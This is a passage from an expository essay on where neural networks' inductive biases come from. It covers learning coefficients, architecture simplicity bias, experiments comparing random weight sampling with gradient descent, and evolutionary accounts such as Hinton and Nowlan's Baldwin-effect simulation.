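Here *m* is a whole number that often equals 1, in which case the second factor disappears. The exponent *λ* is the learning coefficient. The first model has *λ* = 1, and the second has *λ* = 1/2 and *m* = 2. In an ordinary statistical model, where each function has only one setting of the *d* weights, *λ* is always *d*/2. Neural networks have many settings for the same function, so *λ* can be much lower. *The Local Learning Coefficient* (Lau, Furman and colleagues, 2023) interprets *λ* as the number of extra bits needed to specify the weights when we halve an error that is already small.

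The theory also describes how data changes the probability of different solutions. After *n* examples, the posterior probability near a solution is roughly proportional to e^(−*nL*) × *n*^(−*λ*), where *L* is the solution's average error on a logarithmic scale and *λ* is its learning coefficient. If two solutions fit equally well but their learning coefficients differ by 1/2, then after 10,000 examples the more degenerate solution, which has the lower coefficient, is about 100 times more probable, ignoring constants and logarithmic corrections.

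A less degenerate solution can still become more probable than a more degenerate one if it fits the data better. Suppose its learning coefficient is 10 higher and its average error is 0.001 lower. After 10,000 examples, its better fit multiplies its relative probability by only e¹⁰, while its lower degeneracy divides it by about e⁹². After a million examples, the factors are e¹⁰⁰⁰ and about e¹³⁸, so the less degenerate solution is now more probable. The posterior can therefore move from degenerate solutions to more accurate ones as data accumulate, without a rule for when to switch.

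### Why degenerate does not mean simple

The learning coefficient and simplicity are different properties, though both seem to explain why random weights favour some functions. A function's Kolmogorov complexity depends on the function itself, apart from the usual constant, while its learning coefficient depends on the architecture. Both of the two-weight models can produce "always 0", but its learning coefficient is 1 in one and 1/2 in the other. In the first model, the function with weights 0.5 and 0.25 has the same learning coefficient as "always 0", so that model has no preference for its simplest function.

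Deep linear networks are a larger example. They have many layers but no activation functions, so they can compute only what a single layer of weights could. Their learning coefficients still depend on the sizes of the layers. Theorists can calculate these coefficients exactly, which makes the networks useful for checking estimates. Furman and Lau (2024), in *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale*, found that their estimates agreed with the exact values in networks of up to 100 million weights.

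A complex function can also take up a large share of weight space. For example, an architecture could output one fixed, patternless table of 128 answers whenever its first weight is positive, so that table would take up half of the weight space. The general upper bound on output probability allows this because the architecture's mapping from weights to functions is itself complex. Ordinary architectures have short descriptions, so the functions that take up large volumes of their weight space should be fairly simple, though some simple functions may still take up small volumes.

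The learning coefficient also describes only how quickly the volume around one solution shrinks, so two regions can have the same coefficient but very different sizes. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) estimates the local volume itself. It counts weights as equivalent if they give similar behaviour, so the estimate also works for networks far from a minimum of the error.

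Degeneracy seems to be related to generalisation. Lau and colleagues trained an image classifier with different step sizes and other settings, and the settings that gave lower learning coefficients also gave higher accuracy on new images. This is a correlation across a few settings, and they did not measure how compressible the learned functions were. Pakman and colleagues regard simplicity bias as more fundamental than volume. They point out that whether a region of weight space generalises well depends on the new cases, so the large volume of good solutions cannot be a basic fact about the network.

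### Architectures that prefer complex functions

Random weights are not guaranteed to give simple functions in every architecture. In *Neural Redshift*, Teney, Hartmann and colleagues (2024) compared many architectures by drawing random weights and evaluating each network on a grid of points. With two inputs, the outputs form a greyscale image, in which a simple function appears as a smooth gradient and a complex one looks like television static. They measured complexity in several ways, including how much of the function is made up of high-frequency waves and how well its values compress, and the measures largely agreed.

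Nearly all random ReLU networks computed simple functions, regardless of their depth or the size of their weights. With tanh, sine or bell-shaped activation functions, complexity rose steeply with both depth and weight size. The number of neurons in each layer did not affect complexity. Multiplying signals inside the network by one another made the functions more complex, even with ReLU.

Two common components, residual connections and layer normalisation, had the opposite effect. A residual connection adds a layer's input to its output, so part of the signal bypasses the activation function. This kept complexity low for every activation function, even in deep networks. Layer normalisation shifts and rescales the numbers within a layer to a standard mean and spread, which removed the effect of weight size. Engineers usually credit both components with making training more stable, but Teney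 and colleagues suggest that their bias towards simplicity may be another reason for their success.

*Spectral complexity of deep neural networks* (2024) supports the result for ReLU by analysing infinitely wide random networks mathematically. It divides activation functions into three classes by how depth affects the network. For ReLU, at least 99 per cent of the variation in a random function comes from a handful of frequencies, even in very deep networks. Low-degree polynomials can therefore match the function's values closely on average, but they match its slopes much less closely, so a random ReLU network appears simpler when we measure its values than when we measure its slopes.

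Teney and colleagues found almost no complex functions among random ReLU networks, but Mingard and colleagues found complexity spread almost evenly in a network with a very similar bias. The difference probably comes from the inputs. On a fine grid, neighbouring points are so close together that a smooth function gives them similar values. With seven yes-or-no inputs, no two points are that close, so a fairly smooth function can still give an irregular string of 128 answers.

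Teney and colleagues also built an architecture with no preference for low frequencies. It sums waves of many frequencies, and its adjustable numbers set each wave's strength and position. With random settings, its output resembles white noise. Gradient descent can train it, but they found the trained network practically useless, much like the learner with a flat prior over the 256 eight-bit strings. They also report that guess-and-check can find ordinary networks that generalise but fails with the wave architecture, as expected if the preference for low frequencies comes from the encoding.

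They conclude that each architecture is biased towards a particular level of complexity, and that a network generalises best when this level suits the target. For example, some networks biased towards higher complexity learned rapidly alternating arithmetic patterns that a ReLU network could only memorise. However, some activation functions failed at every setting, so a suitable level of complexity did not guarantee success.

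The same components matter in transformers, the architecture behind modern language models. Teney and colleagues gave GPT-2, an early language model, random weights and one random starting token, and had it generate 100 more. The sequences were fairly repetitive, perhaps partly because they always took the most probable next token, which can easily lead to loops. But when they kept this method and changed only the activation function, ReLU lowered the complexity of the sequences, while tanh and sine raised it.

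In *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (2025), Teney, Jiang and colleagues searched automatically for better activation functions. An inner loop trained a network with a fixed activation function, and an outer loop adjusted that function to improve predictions on held-back data. For image classification, a search that began with ReLU ended with a smoothed version very similar to the widely used GELU, while a search that began with a flat line found wave-like functions that worked about as well. For some other kinds of task, the best activation functions favoured more complex solutions. On photographs of house numbers, networks with different activation functions reached different accuracies at the same measured complexity, so two encodings can be equally biased towards simplicity and still differ in how well they generalise.

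## Whether random sampling of networks generalises as well as gradient descent

Training must preserve the bias of untrained networks for that bias to explain how trained networks generalise. Drawing weights at random until some fit the training data would preserve it exactly, but gradient descent could reach some of the weights that fit far more often than random draws would.

Researchers have two explanations for why a network with more weights than training examples usually works on new cases when it fits the examples. Gradient descent may favour weight settings that generalise, or most of the settings that fit the data may generalise, so that almost any search method would find a good one. Nobody writes this bias as a rule in either case, but random search could produce it only if the second explanation is right.

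### How gradient descent can steer

Suppose a learner must find the threshold between small and large numbers from only two examples, 2 (small) and 8 (large). Any threshold between 2 and 8 fits both. If guess-and-check draws thresholds uniformly at random, it is equally likely to return any of them. Gradient descent, adjusting one weight and one offset, converges to a threshold of 5, which is as far as possible from both examples.

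When a linear boundary can separate two classes, gradient descent converges to the boundary with the largest margin, which is the distance from the boundary to the nearest example. Soudry and colleagues proved this in 2018, according to Pakman and colleagues.

This happens because the usual error measure for classification never reaches zero. It keeps falling as an example's score moves further onto the correct side, so the weights keep growing even after every example is on the correct side. An example with a score of 2 adds about 2,800 times as much error as one with a score of 10. If the weights double, the scores become 4 and 20, and the ratio rises to almost 9 million. Later steps therefore depend almost entirely on the examples nearest the boundary and move the boundary away from them.

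Steering towards a large margin can improve on random sampling even when the prior matches the true distribution perfectly. If the true threshold is equally likely to be anywhere between 2 and 8, a threshold of 5, which has the largest margin, misses it by 1.5 on average, while a threshold drawn at random from that range misses it by 2.

### The volume hypothesis

Chiang and colleagues proposed the other explanation in 2022 and called it the volume hypothesis. In *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?*, Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues (2025) define the volume of a set of weight settings as its posterior probability, given that the weights fit the training data. Under the hypothesis, settings that generalise well have far more volume than those that do not. If so, guess-and-check should generalise well without any steering, because it draws from this posterior.

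Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues had already tested a similar idea in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (2020). SGD is stochastic gradient descent, the usual form of gradient descent, which computes each step from a small random batch of training examples. They trained networks on 10,000 images to tell even handwritten digits from odd ones, then recorded each network's answers on 100 other images. They counted two networks as computing the same function if all 100 answers agreed, which gives 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, possible functions.

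They repeated the training a million times from different random weights and compared how often each function appeared with its estimated posterior probability. The average error was 1.88 per cent for SGD and 1.61 per cent for the posterior. The same few tens of functions accounted for 90 per cent of the results under each method. The 913 functions that appeared under both methods made up 97.7 per cent of the training runs and 99.96 per cent of the posterior.

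Mingard and colleagues concluded that the bias comes mainly from the architecture and that the optimiser makes only secondary differences. In one set of runs, the average error ranged from 1.13 to 2.67 per cent across batch sizes, whereas a function picked uniformly from those that fit the training data would be wrong half the time. This suggests that nearly all of the bias can arise without a directed optimiser.

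They attribute the agreement to enormous differences in how much weight space each function takes up. If one function takes up billions of times more than another, training probably also reaches it from many more starting points. They compare this with the "arrival of the frequent" in evolution, where the forms that random genomes produce most often tend to appear first. Randomising a fifth of the training labels made the differences in volume smaller, and the agreement was then much weaker. The functions found by both methods made up 99.3 per cent of the posterior but only 24.3 per cent of the training runs. SGD also generalised worse in this case, with an average error of 13.4 per cent against 5.8 per cent for the posterior.

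However, Mingard and colleagues calculated the posterior with an approximation instead of drawing random weights and checking them. The approximation is exact only for infinitely wide networks, although they used layers of 1,024 neurons to stay close to that limit. The match between functions is also less detailed than it sounds, because they found that errors on different images were nearly independent. A function's probability is therefore roughly the product of a separate probability for each image, so any two methods that tend to fail on the same images will give similar probabilities to the same functions, even if the methods have little else in common.

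### Drawing actual weights

Chiang and colleagues used guess-and-check on real networks and reported that it generalised about as well as SGD. Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, traced much of this agreement to the initial weights used in training.

SGD and guess-and-check each produced 2,000 networks that correctly classified the same 16 images of the digits 0 and 7. When every weight began between −1 and 1, as in the earlier experiments, SGD reached an average accuracy of 83.6 per cent on new images and guess-and-check reached 82.8 per cent. With standard starting weights, which are scaled to the size of each layer, SGD reached 96.3 per cent.

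The original starting weights were so large that the networks produced extreme scores. Once a network classified all the examples correctly, the loss and its gradient were close to zero, so training almost stopped before it could increase the margin. Guess-and-check gave similar results with either range of weights, because rescaling a layer's weights does not change how these ReLU networks classify examples.

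Guess-and-check still did much better than chance, which is 50 per cent here. It beat chance by about 33 percentage points, compared with 46 for SGD, but made more than four times as many errors as SGD. The share of the bias that needs no directed optimiser is therefore large when measured by improvement over chance, but much less impressive when measured by number of errors.

Peleg and Hein also started SGD from weights found by guess-and-check. These weights already fitted every training example, but further training improved accuracy on new images in almost all cases. The improvement cannot come from finding a fit, so this is strong evidence that SGD steers towards networks that generalise better.

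Peleg and Hein also disputed how Chiang and colleagues compared networks of different widths. Larger weights can lower the error without changing any answer, so a fair comparison has to correct for the size of the weights. Chiang and colleagues divided each score by the product of the sizes of the layers' weights, and found that guess-and-check improved with width among networks with similar corrected error. Peleg and Hein instead divided by an estimate of how sharply the score changes with the input, which is more closely related to the margin, and found that guess-and-check got worse with width. They therefore based their main conclusions on average test accuracy, which needs no correction.

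By that measure, wider networks generalised better when trained with SGD, while width made little difference to guess-and-check. Peleg and Hein therefore credit the benefit of width to the optimiser. Adding layers consistently worsened the results of guess-and-check, and either worsened those of SGD or left them unchanged, so they attribute the harm from depth to the architecture. They suspect, however, that depth would help guess-and-check with enough data.

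They could not test this, because guess-and-check quickly becomes too slow. Their largest training sets had 32 images. Tossing a coin for each answer would fit 32 yes-or-no labels about once in 4.3 billion attempts, and each extra image would double the number of attempts needed.

### Two theorems about width and depth

Alexander and colleagues avoided the computation that sampling requires by proving theorems about matrix factorisation, a simplified model that theorists often study in place of full networks. The task is to recover a table of numbers from fewer measurements than the table has entries, which is possible if the table is simple enough. For example, suppose every row is a multiple of the first (rank one). If the first row is 1, 2 and the second row starts with 3, the missing entry must be 6, whereas without that assumption it could be any number.

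The learner produces its table by multiplying several matrices of weights, sometimes with an activation function in between. Depth is the number of matrices, and width is the size of the inner dimensions.

The theorem about width covers activation functions such as tanh, for which reversing the sign of the input reverses the sign of the output, and matrices multiplied without any activation function. As width increases, guess-and-check gets worse until it does no better than a single random draw that ignores the data. Each entry in the table is a sum of many small random terms, so in a very wide model the entries behave like independent draws from a bell curve. Knowing three entries of the small table then doesn't help predict the fourth, just as knowing six bits doesn't help predict the other two under a flat prior.

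Gradient descent can still recover the table. An earlier theorem, which Alexander and colleagues restate, shows that it does so in a model with two matrices and no activation function if it starts from small enough weights and the measurements meet a technical condition. Alexander and colleagues believe this is the first proven case in which gradient descent generalises better than guess-and-check. Useful bias therefore depends on the optimiser, at least in this model.

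Depth has the opposite effect. With no activation function, the probability that guess-and-check returns a fitting table that generalises badly shrinks at least as fast as 1/depth, up to a constant. Multiplying many random matrices exaggerates differences in how much they stretch each direction. If each matrix stretched one direction twice as much as another, ten of them would stretch it 1,024 times as much. The product is therefore close to rank one, as the simple table requires.

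This theorem assumes that the true table has rank one, so the encoding favours the right kind of answer. If the rows of the true table were unrelated, greater depth would presumably make guess-and-check worse. That may be why depth helps here but harmed guess-and-check in Peleg and Hein's experiments with images.

Alexander and colleagues confirmed both trends in experiments using five-by-five tables and 15 measurements. But the theorems contain unspecified constants, so they cannot be used to calculate how wide or deep a real network must be. The theorem about width also fixes in advance how closely the table must fit the measurements, which leaves open whether guess-and-check would generalise well if a closer fit were required as width increased.

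The result about width seems to conflict with that of Mingard and colleagues, who calculated an error of only 1.61 per cent for infinitely wide networks. The difference probably comes from the inputs. In matrix factorisation, each column of the table is the model's output for an input that shares nothing with the others, so learning about one column need not affect another. But two images of the digit 7 share many dark pixels, so even a very wide random network tends to give them similar outputs.

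### Counting networks that are too rare to draw

Pakman and colleagues noticed that experiments favouring gradient descent had used very little data. To study larger training sets, they needed to predict what guess-and-check would return without running it, because picking each label at random from ten classes would fit 600 labels only about once in 10⁶⁰⁰ attempts.

Each network's weights could only be 1 or −1, so the number of possible networks was finite. The base network had about 76,000 weights, and its first layer scanned the image with small filters. A deeper version had a second such layer, and a wider version had twice as many neurons in its hidden layer and about 152,000 weights. The training sets contained 30, 300 or 600 images from MNIST or Fashion-MNIST, a similar collection of clothing pictures, with equal numbers from all ten classes.

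For each training accuracy *A* and test accuracy *Q*, let *g*(*A*, *Q*) be the number of networks with those accuracies. Pakman and colleagues estimated these numbers with the Wang–Landau algorithm, which physicists developed for counting the states of a material. Suppose one group contains 1,000 times as many networks as another. An ordinary random walk would spend about 1,000 times as long in the larger group. If a correction makes the walk spend equal time in both, the size of that correction reveals the ratio between the groups. The algorithm finds the correction as follows:

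1. Set every estimate of *g* to 1, and set a factor *f* to about 2.718.
2. Flip a few weights at random, typically between three and nine, and measure the new network's training and test accuracy.
3. Divide the estimate of *g* for the old network's accuracies by the estimate for the new network's. Accept the change with this probability, or always if the result is above 1.
4. Multiply the estimate for the current network's accuracies by *f*, which discourages the walk from returning there, and record the visit.
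5. When the walk has visited all combinations of accuracies about equally often, replace *f* with its square root, clear the record of visits and continue from step 2.

The corrections become finer as *f* approaches 1, and Pakman and colleagues stopped when the logarithm of *f* had halved 17 times. To save time, they considered only networks with at most five training errors and test accuracies within a limited range. They divided this range into overlapping parts, each with its own walk, and let neighbouring walks exchange networks. The longest run still took 645 hours. The method needs the correct answers for the test images, so it can measure how well random sampling would perform but cannot be used to train networks.

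The number of networks with no training errors peaked at a particular test accuracy and fell steeply on either side. Guess-and-check would therefore almost always return a network whose test accuracy was close to that peak. The table compares the test accuracy at the peak with the average test accuracy after training, in per cent. Full-batch gradient descent uses all the training examples at every step.

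| Images | Network | Training examples | Random sampling | Full-batch gradient descent | SGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Base | 30 | 28.5 | 58.7 | 55.9 |
| MNIST | Base | 300 | 66.6 | 83.2 | 78.3 |
| MNIST | Base | 600 | 75.0 | 88.5 | 81.7 |
| MNIST | Deeper | 30 | 29.5 | 55.2 | 46.2 |
| MNIST | Deeper | 300 | 70.5 | 78.8 | 77.0 |
| MNIST | Deeper | 600 | 72.9 | 85.5 | 80.0 |
| MNIST | Wider | 30 | 30.9 | 59.5 | 58.0 |
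| MNIST | Wider | 300 | 68.7 | 84.1 | 83.6 |
| MNIST | Wider | 600 | 77.1 | 89.0 | 87.3 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Base | 30 | 31.7 | 58.8 | 56.3 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Base | 300 | 62.1 | 76.5 | 69.4 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Base | 600 | 67.3 | 76.4 | 75.7 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Deeper | 30 | 32.4 | 53.6 | 49.9 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Deeper | 300 | 61.5 | 72.8 | 67.6 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Deeper | 600 | 65.6 | 71.0 | 72.4 |
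| Fashion-MNIST | Wider | 30 | 33.4 | 61.2 | 59.0 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Wider | 300 | 62.0 | 77.5 | 76.9 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Wider | 600 | 68.1 | 79.6 | 79.8 |

For the base network on MNIST, the gap between random sampling and full-batch gradient descent fell from about 30 percentage points with 30 examples to 13.5 with 600. The gap was smaller with 600 examples than with 30 for every network and form of training, but it never closed, and in four of the twelve comparisons it widened between 300 and 600 examples.

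Pakman and colleagues conclude that steering by gradient descent is essential when data are scarce and that the architecture matters more as data increase. Results on MNIST, where chance accuracy is 10 per cent, support this. With 30 examples, random sampling gave the base network 38 per cent of the improvement over chance that full-batch gradient descent gave it. With 600 examples, the figure was 83 per cent. Mingard and colleagues likewise found that the functions from SGD matched the posterior more closely as the training set grew from 1,000 to 20,000 images.

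The trend is less clear when measured by errors. With 30 MNIST examples, random sampling made 1.7 times as many errors as full-batch gradient descent in the base network, and with 600 it made 2.2 times as many. The ratio also rose for the other two networks on MNIST but fell for all three on Fashion-MNIST. The accuracy gap on MNIST may therefore have shrunk partly because both methods approached 100 per cent accuracy.

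Full-batch gradient descent was more accurate than SGD in 16 of the 18 rows, so the advantage over random sampling doesn't seem to come from the random choice of batches. But both used the Adam optimiser and BinaryConnect, which adjusts continuous weights but runs the network with only their signs, so neither was plain gradient descent. Better settings might have widened the gaps, as better starting weights did for Peleg and Hein. The networks are tiny by modern standards, and Pakman and colleagues caution that networks with continuous weights may behave differently.

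### When random sampling does better

In *High-entropy advantage in neural networks' generalizability* (2026), Yang, Zhang and colleagues found that typical networks that fit the training data can generalise better than trained ones. They used a related counting method for networks with continuous weights, and defined entropy as the logarithm of the volume of weight space with a given training error and test performance. Across four tasks, the states with the highest entropy at low training error generally performed better than networks trained with SGD. In these cases, the bias did not require a directed optimiser. The advantage was larger in narrow networks, and in one task it faded when the network was 1,000 neurons wide.

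*Correlation between entropy and generalizability in a neural network* (Zhang, 2022) had earlier studied a small network that classified points arranged in spirals. Most of the volume of parameter space with no training errors gave very high test accuracy, and this accuracy was higher in deeper networks.

Pakman and colleagues attribute the difference between these findings and Peleg and Hein's to the amount of data, but this explanation is incomplete. The MNIST test in Yang and colleagues' 2025 preprint used only 250 training images, and with 300 images, full-batch gradient descent still led by 16.6 points in Pakman and colleagues' base network. The amount of data relative to network size may matter more. Yang and colleagues' MNIST network had 362 weights, or about 1.4 per training image, while Pakman and colleagues' base network had about 127 per image even with 600 images. The difference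 between continuous and binary weights could also contribute.

Gradient descent may even hinder generalisation in tasks that show grokking, where a network fits its training data early but generalises only much later. *Is Grokking a Computational Glass Relaxation?* compares the early fit to a liquid that cools too quickly and sets as a disordered glass. On this account, gradient-based training settles too soon on weights that fit the data but do not generalise.

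*The Grokked Illusion* (2026) reports a related difference in networks that had learned modular arithmetic, in which numbers wrap around as on a clock. After memorising new, noisy data, high-entropy networks kept about 95 per cent accuracy on the original task, while networks trained with AdamW, a common form of gradient descent, fell to about 75 per cent. But AdamW normally includes a written rule that shrinks the weights, so gradient descent alone may not explain the drop.

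## How selection over generations gives learners their biases

Guess-and-check and gradient descent both search for a hypothesis within a single learner. A slower search can vary the learners themselves at random and keep those that benefited from what they learned. The survivors have biases that suited the conditions they survived in.

Suppose each creature in a population must predict the last two bits of an eight-bit string from the first six. In their environment, nine in ten strings repeat a pair of bits. Most creatures guess at random and are right a quarter of the time, but one in a thousand inherits a tendency to expect the latest pair again and is right 90 per cent of the time. If creatures leave offspring in proportion to how often they are right, those that expect repetition multiply 3.6 times as fast as the others and make up over two-thirds of the population after six generations.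 Most of the population then has a bias towards repetition, though nobody wrote a rule that favours it.

The example works because one inherited tendency covers every string. If the population had started as an even sample of all possible ways to answer, the survivors would do no better than chance on new beginnings, like the survivors in the infinite population that Ebtekar and colleagues imagined. The outer search therefore also needs a starting bias.

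### Quine and Campbell

In *Natural Kinds*, the philosopher Quine (1969) used selection to explain why human inductions succeed as often as they do. He started partly from Nelson Goodman's puzzle about "grue", a word for things that are green if examined before a certain future date and blue otherwise. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, so we cannot tell from the observations alone which to expect next. People expect green because green things seem similar to one another and grue things do not. This sense of similarity is an inductive bias because it determines which features people carry over from old cases to new ones.

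Quine thought that people are born with a sense of similarity, and that it suits the world because natural selection shaped it. Creatures that are persistently wrong in their inductions, he wrote, have "a pathetic but praiseworthy tendency to die before reproducing their kind". He also thought that this sense changes as a person grows up, and that science eventually replaces it with similarities that depend on theory. Colour, for example, is a good guide to food but matters little in physics.

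The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Epistemology*, which credits the psychologist Donald Campbell with coining that term, separates the evolution of cognitive mechanisms from the evolution of theories. Quine's subject here is the first, while Campbell's principle of blind variation and selective retention covers both. As Principia Cybernetica Web explains it, the lowest-level processes generate candidates without foresight, and the world eliminates the bad ones. Knowledge retained from earlier trials can then be used to reject new candidates before the world tests them. An animal that remembers which berries made it ill can reject them by taste, without getting ill again. Campbell called such knowledge a vicarious selector and arranged these selectors in a hierarchy in which each can itself vary and undergo selection.

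Most searches in daily life are not blind, because people have some idea of what will work. *The Principle of Blind Variation* follows Campbell in tracing this foresight back to earlier blind trials. However, if any successful foresight counts as evidence of such trials, the claim is true by definition and no observation could refute it. *Without Miracles* concedes that one version of the claim has this problem, but argues that a testable version is possible.

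Simonton (2013), in *Creative Thought as Blind Variation and Selective Retention*, blames the long dispute over Campbell's theory on a failure to define "blind". He describes each idea by its probability of arising, its usefulness, and what the thinker already knew about its usefulness. Suppose someone could think of ten ideas, one of which works. Her search is blind if all ten are equally likely to occur to her, and sighted if the working idea is the most likely because she already knows it works. Blindness is then a matter of degree. A simulation can test whether blind search can produce useful biases, which is a much weaker claim than that all knowledge began with blind search.

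### How learning can guide evolution

In *How Learning Can Guide Evolution*, Hinton and Nowlan (1987) simulated a problem they chose to be extremely hard for evolution alone. Each organism has a neural network with 20 possible connections, and only one arrangement of them is useful. A network with 19 correct connections is no better than one with none. Each connection has its own gene, which comes in three forms: 1 makes the connection, 0 leaves it out, and ? installs a switch that the organism can set during its life.

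Turney, in *How to Shift Bias*, gives the numbers. The population has 1,000 organisms, and at the start each gene is 1 with probability 1/4, 0 with probability 1/4, and ? with probability 1/2. Each organism has up to 1,000 trials in its lifetime. On each trial it sets all its switches at random, and if the useful network appears, the organism recognises it and stops. An organism that succeeds after *i* trials has a fitness of

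1 + 19(1000 − *i*)/1000

An organism born with the complete network has a fitness of 20, and one that never finds it has a fitness of 1. Fitter organisms tend to have more offspring. The offspring inherit the genes, including the question marks, but not the settings their parents learned.

Hinton and Nowlan claim that a learning trial can be almost as helpful to evolution as a whole new organism. In the first generation, a connection is right on a given trial with probability 1/4 + 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/2, so a trial has a 1/2²⁰ chance of finding the useful network. A new organism whose genes are all 0 or 1 at random has the same chance. A thousand trials help somewhat less than a thousand organisms, because an organism with one wrong fixed gene fails every time, and only about three of the first 1,000 have no wrong fixed genes. Even so, the chance that at least one organism succeeds in the first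 generation is about 43 per cent, compared with about 0.1 per cent without learning.

Learning also makes partial success visible to selection. The fitness formula gives these averages for organisms whose fixed genes are all correct:

| Connections left to learning | Average trials needed, without a limit | Average fitness |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 32,768 | 1.3 |
| 12 | 4,096 | 3.1 |
| 9 | 512 | 11.6 |
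| 6 | 64 | 18.8 |
| 3 | 8 | 19.8 |
| 0 | 0 | 20.0 |

An organism with 11 correct genes and nine switches is almost four times as fit as one with eight correct genes and 12 switches, because it usually finds the useful network sooner. Its offspring inherit the extra correct genes and learn quickly too. Over many generations, genes come to fix connections that earlier organisms had to learn, although no information passes from the learned settings to the genes. Biologists call this the Baldwin effect, after James Mark Baldwin, who proposed it in 1896. *Cooperation as well as learning* (2024) describes it as giving value to a partial set of genes that would otherwise be useless.

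Learning also helps when organisms mate. Hinton and Nowlan calculate that without learning, a perfect genome would leave fewer than one equally good child on average, because mixing it with a different genome would probably ruin it. Learning raises that number above one, because a child that receives a switch in place of a correct gene can still learn the right setting.

Turney reports that after 50 generations no 0 genes remained, about 55 per cent of genes were 1, and about 45 per cent were still question marks. A typical organism was therefore born with 11 connections and learned the other nine. Each correct gene halves the number of trials an organism needs, so these 11 genes supply 11 bits of bias.

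Selection has much less effect on the last few switches. The table shows that replacing the final three with correct genes raises fitness by less than 1 per cent. Turney describes a later study by Harvey, who ran the simulation for 500 generations. The question marks became rarer but never disappeared, because mutation kept producing new ones.

Hinton and Nowlan decided in advance which network was useful, that the organisms could recognise it, and that faster learning would give higher fitness. This last choice effectively penalised time spent learning. Without it, there would be almost no selection for replacing a switch that organisms always managed to set in time with an inborn connection. The number of connections that became inborn, and the order in which they did so, emerged without being specified.

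*Evolution and Learning in Neural Networks* points out that the model's organisms search at random rather than truly learn. They also face only one problem, so the simulation cannot show whether the evolved bias helps with new cases. Hinton and Nowlan add that the Baldwin effect matters only where evolution would struggle without it. If real problems already reward small improvements, biologists have little need to invoke the effect.

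### When instinct replaces learning

Turney built a second model to study bias more directly. An organism must give the right answer, 0 or 1, to each of 32 inputs. In training, it sees an answer for every input, each with a small probability of being wrong. It then takes a test whose answers have the same error rate, and its fitness is zero unless it matches all 32. For each input, the genome holds an instinctive answer and the probability that the organism follows its instinct when the training answer disagrees.

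Errors in training can mislead a learner but not an organism that relies on correct instincts. With an error rate of 1 per cent, a pure learner passes the test 53 per cent of the time, while an organism with 32 correct instincts passes 72 per cent of the time. However, about half of all instincts are wrong at the start, and strong instincts are disastrous when they are wrong.

In a population of 1,000, reliance on instinct first fell and then rose as the instincts improved. After 10,000 generations, the instincts were almost all correct. Organisms followed them rather than the training data 54 per cent of the time when the error rate was 0.1 per cent, and 79 per cent of the time when it was 1 per cent. Turney chose the error rates, which made instinct more or less valuable, but nobody set how often the organisms relied on it.

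Starting with strong instincts delayed the process. When Turney gave the first generation random instincts that it followed 86 per cent of the time, no organism passed the test until generation 559, compared with generation 5 in the original run. He also removed the genes for reliance on instinct and set the level of reliance himself, using different schedules. A schedule that moved steadily from pure learning to pure instinct gave better results than any of three fixed levels. Turney concludes that a learning system that can change its own bias should generally begin with a weak one and strengthen it later.

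The correct answer to every input in these runs was 1, about as simple as a target can be. But each input had its own genes, and nothing in the genome favoured 1 over 0, so any patternless list of 32 answers would have evolved just as easily. The same is true of the 20 connections in Hinton and Nowlan's model. In both models, selection produces a strong bias towards whatever worked before, but no preference for simplicity.

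### Goals that change and share parts

A bias that only stores past answers does not help with new problems. In *Spontaneous evolution of modularity and network motifs*, Nadav Kashtan and Uri Alon (2005) evolved electronic circuits while switching the goal every 20 generations. The circuits used only NAND logic gates, which output 0 only if both inputs are 1. One goal was to report whether the first two of four inputs differed *and* the last two differed. The other replaced "and" with "or".

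With a fixed goal, the circuits usually evolved into working designs with no separate parts. When the goals alternated, they evolved one part that compared the first two inputs, another that compared the last two, and a third that combined the results. Such a circuit can adapt quickly when the goal switches, because it can keep the eight NAND gates that make the two comparisons (four each) and change only the last few, which form either an "and" (two gates) or an "or" (three gates).

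The modules emerged without any reward for separate parts, but Kashtan and Alon did choose goals that shared the same two comparisons and set the schedule on which the goals changed. The circuits became well suited to new combinations of familiar parts because their past goals had been such combinations. Goals that changed without sharing parts did not have the same effect.

Kouvaris, Clune and colleagues (2017), in *How evolution learns to generalise*, tested adaptation to forms that had never been under selection. Their simulated genomes set the starting activity of each gene and how strongly the genes affected one another, and development turned these into an adult form. Selection favoured several forms in turn, all from the same family. The researchers then examined which forms development produced from new starting activities.

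The risk here resembles overfitting. Suppose the family combines four body parts, each with two variants, which makes 16 forms. If past environments favoured only three of them, two body parts may have varied together by coincidence. A genome that encodes this coincidence can reproduce the three old forms but is unlikely to produce most of the other 13. Kouvaris and colleagues found that development generalised better to unseen members of the family when connections between genes were penalised or the environment was noisy. A penalty can remove weak connections that reflect only a coincidence, while connections within a body part survive because they are useful in every environment.

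The researchers wrote a preference for simplicity into fitness through the connection cost. Real organisms may well face a similar penalty, since they have to make and maintain the molecules involved, but in the simulation it was imposed explicitly. The runs with environmental noise are therefore better evidence that selection can improve generalisation without a written preference for simple development. In both cases, the researchers also arranged for the unseen forms to share their structure with the old ones.

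### Designers as the outer search

People search in a similar way when they develop learning systems. They try architectures, training methods and starting weights, keep the ones that work, and modify them again. Muhlstein (2020), in *The Relativity of Induction*, argues that this history helps explain why deep learning works better than theory predicts. He imagines a chain of learners in which the first starts with an arbitrary prior and each later one starts with its predecessor's posterior. The last learner inherits the results of everything the chain observed, so its bias seems remarkably good when that learner is viewed alone.

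On this account, evolution shaped human brains, culture added to what people know, and researchers built some of that knowledge into the networks they designed. A network trained on a new dataset is only the latest learner in this chain. Muhlstein therefore counts the researcher as part of the learning system.

He illustrates the importance of such choices with two models, the line *y* = *Ax* + *b* and the parabola *y* = *x*² + *Ax* + *b*. Each has two adjustable numbers, so they are equally complex by standard measures of what a model can fit. If both are fitted to the points (0, 0) and (1, 1), the line predicts that *y* is 2 when *x* is 2, and the parabola predicts 4. A researcher who has watched falling objects may choose the parabola, and its success would partly reflect those earlier observations.

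Muhlstein's argument is plausible, but he does not measure how much of a network's bias comes from earlier trials. Picking the best of 1,000 designs can supply at most about ten bits of information about what works, because ten bits are enough to identify one design among 1,000. A hundred successive choices among ten designs could supply at most about 330 bits, but the actual amount may be smaller because many of the choices may reflect luck or fashion.

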